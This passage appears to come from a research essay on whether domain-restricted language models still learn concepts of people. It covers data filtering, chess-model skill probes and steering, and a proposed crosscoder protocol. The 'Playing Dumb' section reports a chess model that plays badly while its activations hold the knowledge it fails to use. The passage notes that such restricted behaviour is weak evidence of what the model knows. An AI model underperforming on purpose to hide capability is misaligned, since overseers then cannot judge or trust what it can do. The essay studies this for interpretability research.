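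The filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when given it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstract too. So a model without stored knowledge of a subject may still have the general concepts needed to understand a passage about it. A chemistry model might likewise make some sense of a paragraph about jealousy if the paragraph explains what jealousy is.

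Filtering individual facts removes much less. *Under the Influence* (2026) compared models trained with and without the text that supported certain facts. Filtering lowered accuracy on those facts by only 3.7 points in one pair of models and 3.2 points in another. In the second pair, trained on Wikipedia, the filtered model missed only 261 facts that the full model got right. The models were small and scored poorly on facts in general, so they had little accuracy to lose. Some filtered models improved on certain kinds of fact.

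The two results suggest that a filter works when it removes a whole subject, but not when a model can learn the same things from the remaining text. Removing biographies and novels probably wouldn't remove concepts of people, because authors of chemistry papers also make claims, doubt other claims and give reasons, and keeping track of those authors can help a model predict the next word.

### What chess models learn about their players

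The strongest evidence that a narrow model can pick up something about people comes from chess. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small language models on 16 million games between people from the website Lichess. The larger model had 16 layers and 50 million parameters. The models took each game as a string of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and learned to predict the next character. Nobody gave them the rules or the players' Elo ratings, which measure playing strength.

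Karvonen then trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether White was rated below 1550 or above 2050. The probe on the larger model was right 90.5 per cent of the time, compared with 69.3 per cent for the same kind of probe on a copy with random weights. The moves carry information about skill, and even a random network preserves some of it, so training accounts for the gap of about 21 points.

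To test whether the model uses this information, Karvonen averaged its activations over 2,000 games between strong players and 2,000 between weak ones, and subtracted one average from the other. Adding or subtracting the resulting vector changed how well the model played against Stockfish, a standard chess program, at its weakest setting:

| Starting position | Wins with no change | Wins after adding the skill vector | Wins after subtracting it |
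|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

For the second row, Karvonen suggests that after 20 random moves, the model predicts the moves weak players would make, because the game so far looks like one of theirs. Adding the skill vector makes it continue as if stronger players were playing. If this is right, the model's play depends on an estimate of who is playing.

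This is probably not much of a concept of a person. The model may represent only how good the recent moves are. Online chess usually pairs opponents of similar strength, so the probe can't easily separate one player's skill from the general level of the game. The experiment also doesn't show that the model represents a player's beliefs or intentions. But a property of people that the training text never stated did become part of how the model works, because it helped to predict what people did.

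Researchers could even more easily imagine a concept of the model itself where none exists. Following earlier work on Othello, Karvonen's probes sorted pieces into "mine" and "yours". In a game transcript, "mine" just means the pieces of the side whose turn it is, so it switches with every move, but someone who found a feature for it might take it for a sense of self.

Karvonen also had to choose in advance to look for skill, and could check the result because Lichess publishes players' ratings. A crosscoder can be trained without choosing a concept in advance. But the skill probe was most accurate at the last layer, while the board probes peaked earlier. Most crosscoders are trained on a middle layer, where an estimate of the player's skill might be harder to detect.

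A later study, *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), shows why a model's play is a poor guide to what it represents. The study examined Maia-2, a chess model that predicts which move a person of a given rating would make, mistakes included. Maia-2 receives the ratings directly, so it is no surprise that it represents skill. The researchers collected more than a million positions in which the model blunders at low ratings but finds the best move at high ones. They then trained probes for 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece.

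The probes were about 96 per cent accurate on average, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating. Even when the model played like a beginner, its activations contained information about the threat it failed to answer. Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the output layer, which holds 8.2 per cent of the model's parameters, and the lowest-rated setting went from choosing the best move 14.4 per cent of the time to 82.8 per cent. So if a restricted model behaves as if it knew nothing about people, that is weak evidence about its internals, especially if its training rewarded that behaviour.

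### Which text to run through both models

Text that suits one model may not suit the other. A chemistry model will produce activations for any string of tokens, including a page of gossip, but its activations on gossip may mean little.

*TimeCapsule* (Grigorian and Yaghoobian, 2026) describes a model with 1.2 billion parameters trained only on texts from 1800 to 1875. When it had to explain a computer, the model fell back on concepts it had and described one as a "hypertrophied lung". In a crosscoder, the general model's feature for computers could then be paired with a decoder vector in the restricted model that really represents swollen organs, and the dictionary would wrongly list a shared feature for computers.

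Comparing the models on text from the restricted field is fairer to both. On prose from its own period, this model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 45.4 per cent lower than that of the older general model GPT-2. Larger modern models did better still, because their broad training covers such prose. A good general model can therefore predict chemistry text at least as well as a chemistry model can, but a chemistry model will predict gossip less well.

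People rarely appear in chemistry papers except as surnames, so most concepts of people may be too rare there for the crosscoder to learn features for them. Researchers could instead choose passages where people matter within the field, such as accident reports, disputes over who discovered something first, and replies to critics. These passages would still resemble the chemistry model's training data, and they would be more likely to activate the general model's concepts of people.

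The restricted model's own writing is another good source of text for the comparison. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, prompts and the two models' answers to them made up about a tenth of the crosscoder's training tokens. Text written by a chemistry model would show which people, if any, it mentions without being asked about them.

Including general text still helps researchers name the features. They can compare the restricted model's prediction error on each passage with the error from predicting tokens by their overall frequency alone. Where the model does no better than this baseline, its activations probably have little to do with the passage's meaning, so a feature that appears shared only on such passages should not count as shared.

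Some domain-restricted models seem to share no input with a general language model, but Karvonen's chess models are an easy case because a general model can read the same transcripts. The general model may use few of its concepts of people when reading a list of moves, but it might well represent a weak player. Researchers could train the crosscoder on transcripts, then run the general model's side alone on ordinary prose to see where a feature is active. If a feature shared with the chess model is also active on stories about beginners, that would help to name it. Nobody has tried this, and the feature could behave quite differently on prose.

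Maia-2 reads board positions, not text, so researchers would have to pair each position with a written description. Protein models are harder because a general model can read a string of letters for amino acids but would be unlikely to represent people while doing so. Pairing each protein with a written description would bring in more concepts, but the two models would then be reading different things. Every link between them would be a correlation across inputs, which is the condition that produces false sharing. For a protein model, probes and a separate SAE look more promising than a crosscoder.

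### A protocol for the test

A full test would need the following steps, in this order, because the later ones are only worth doing if the earlier ones succeed.

1. Rehearse on chess. Train one small model on games between people and another on games that a program generates at random, so that no player's skill exists to learn. Both models read the same kind of transcript, and Karvonen's results show what the crosscoder should find. If it can't identify skill as something that only the first model has learned, a test on larger models would mean little.

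2. Choose twins if they exist. Add a third model, trained on the unfiltered text from a different random start. Comparing the two unfiltered models shows how many differences arise by chance.

3. Assemble text from the restricted field, with extra passages that involve people, some of the restricted model's own writing, and some general text. Record how well the restricted model predicts each kind.

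4. Train several crosscoders that differ in their random start, their size and the layer they read, including a late layer. Include some that reserve features for each model. Do not force any feature to have the same decoder vector in both models if the models learned separately, because that makes it shared by design.

5. Measure the rate of false sharing. Train the same crosscoder on the general model and a copy of the restricted model with random weights. If the real comparison lists 200 shared features about people and the random copy yields 150, most of the 200 need no explanation beyond the words in the text. Planting a known concept of people in the restricted model, about as rare as the ones that matter, gives the opposite check.

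6. Test each remaining feature by predicting its strength from the restricted model's activations alone. Use passages in which the same word does and does not refer to a person. For concepts of the model itself, the passages should separate questions to the model from other uses of "you", since a chemistry model has read many instructions to the reader. Gemma's feature for questions about its own experiences passed a test of this kind.

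7. Steer the restricted model with the features that pass, on tasks from its own field, and compare the effect with random vectors of the same length. In a chemistry model, a feature for mistaken belief might change how it continues a paper that disputes an earlier one. If steering changes nothing, the feature may reflect information that the model carries but doesn't use.

8. Look through the features that only the restricted model has, and compare their strengths with facts about the people behind the text. For chemistry papers, these could include the author, the laboratory, the year and whether other chemists later withdrew the result. Lichess ratings did this job for the chess models. A feature that follows such a fact closely, after allowing for the subject of the paper, may be a concept of people that the general model does not share.
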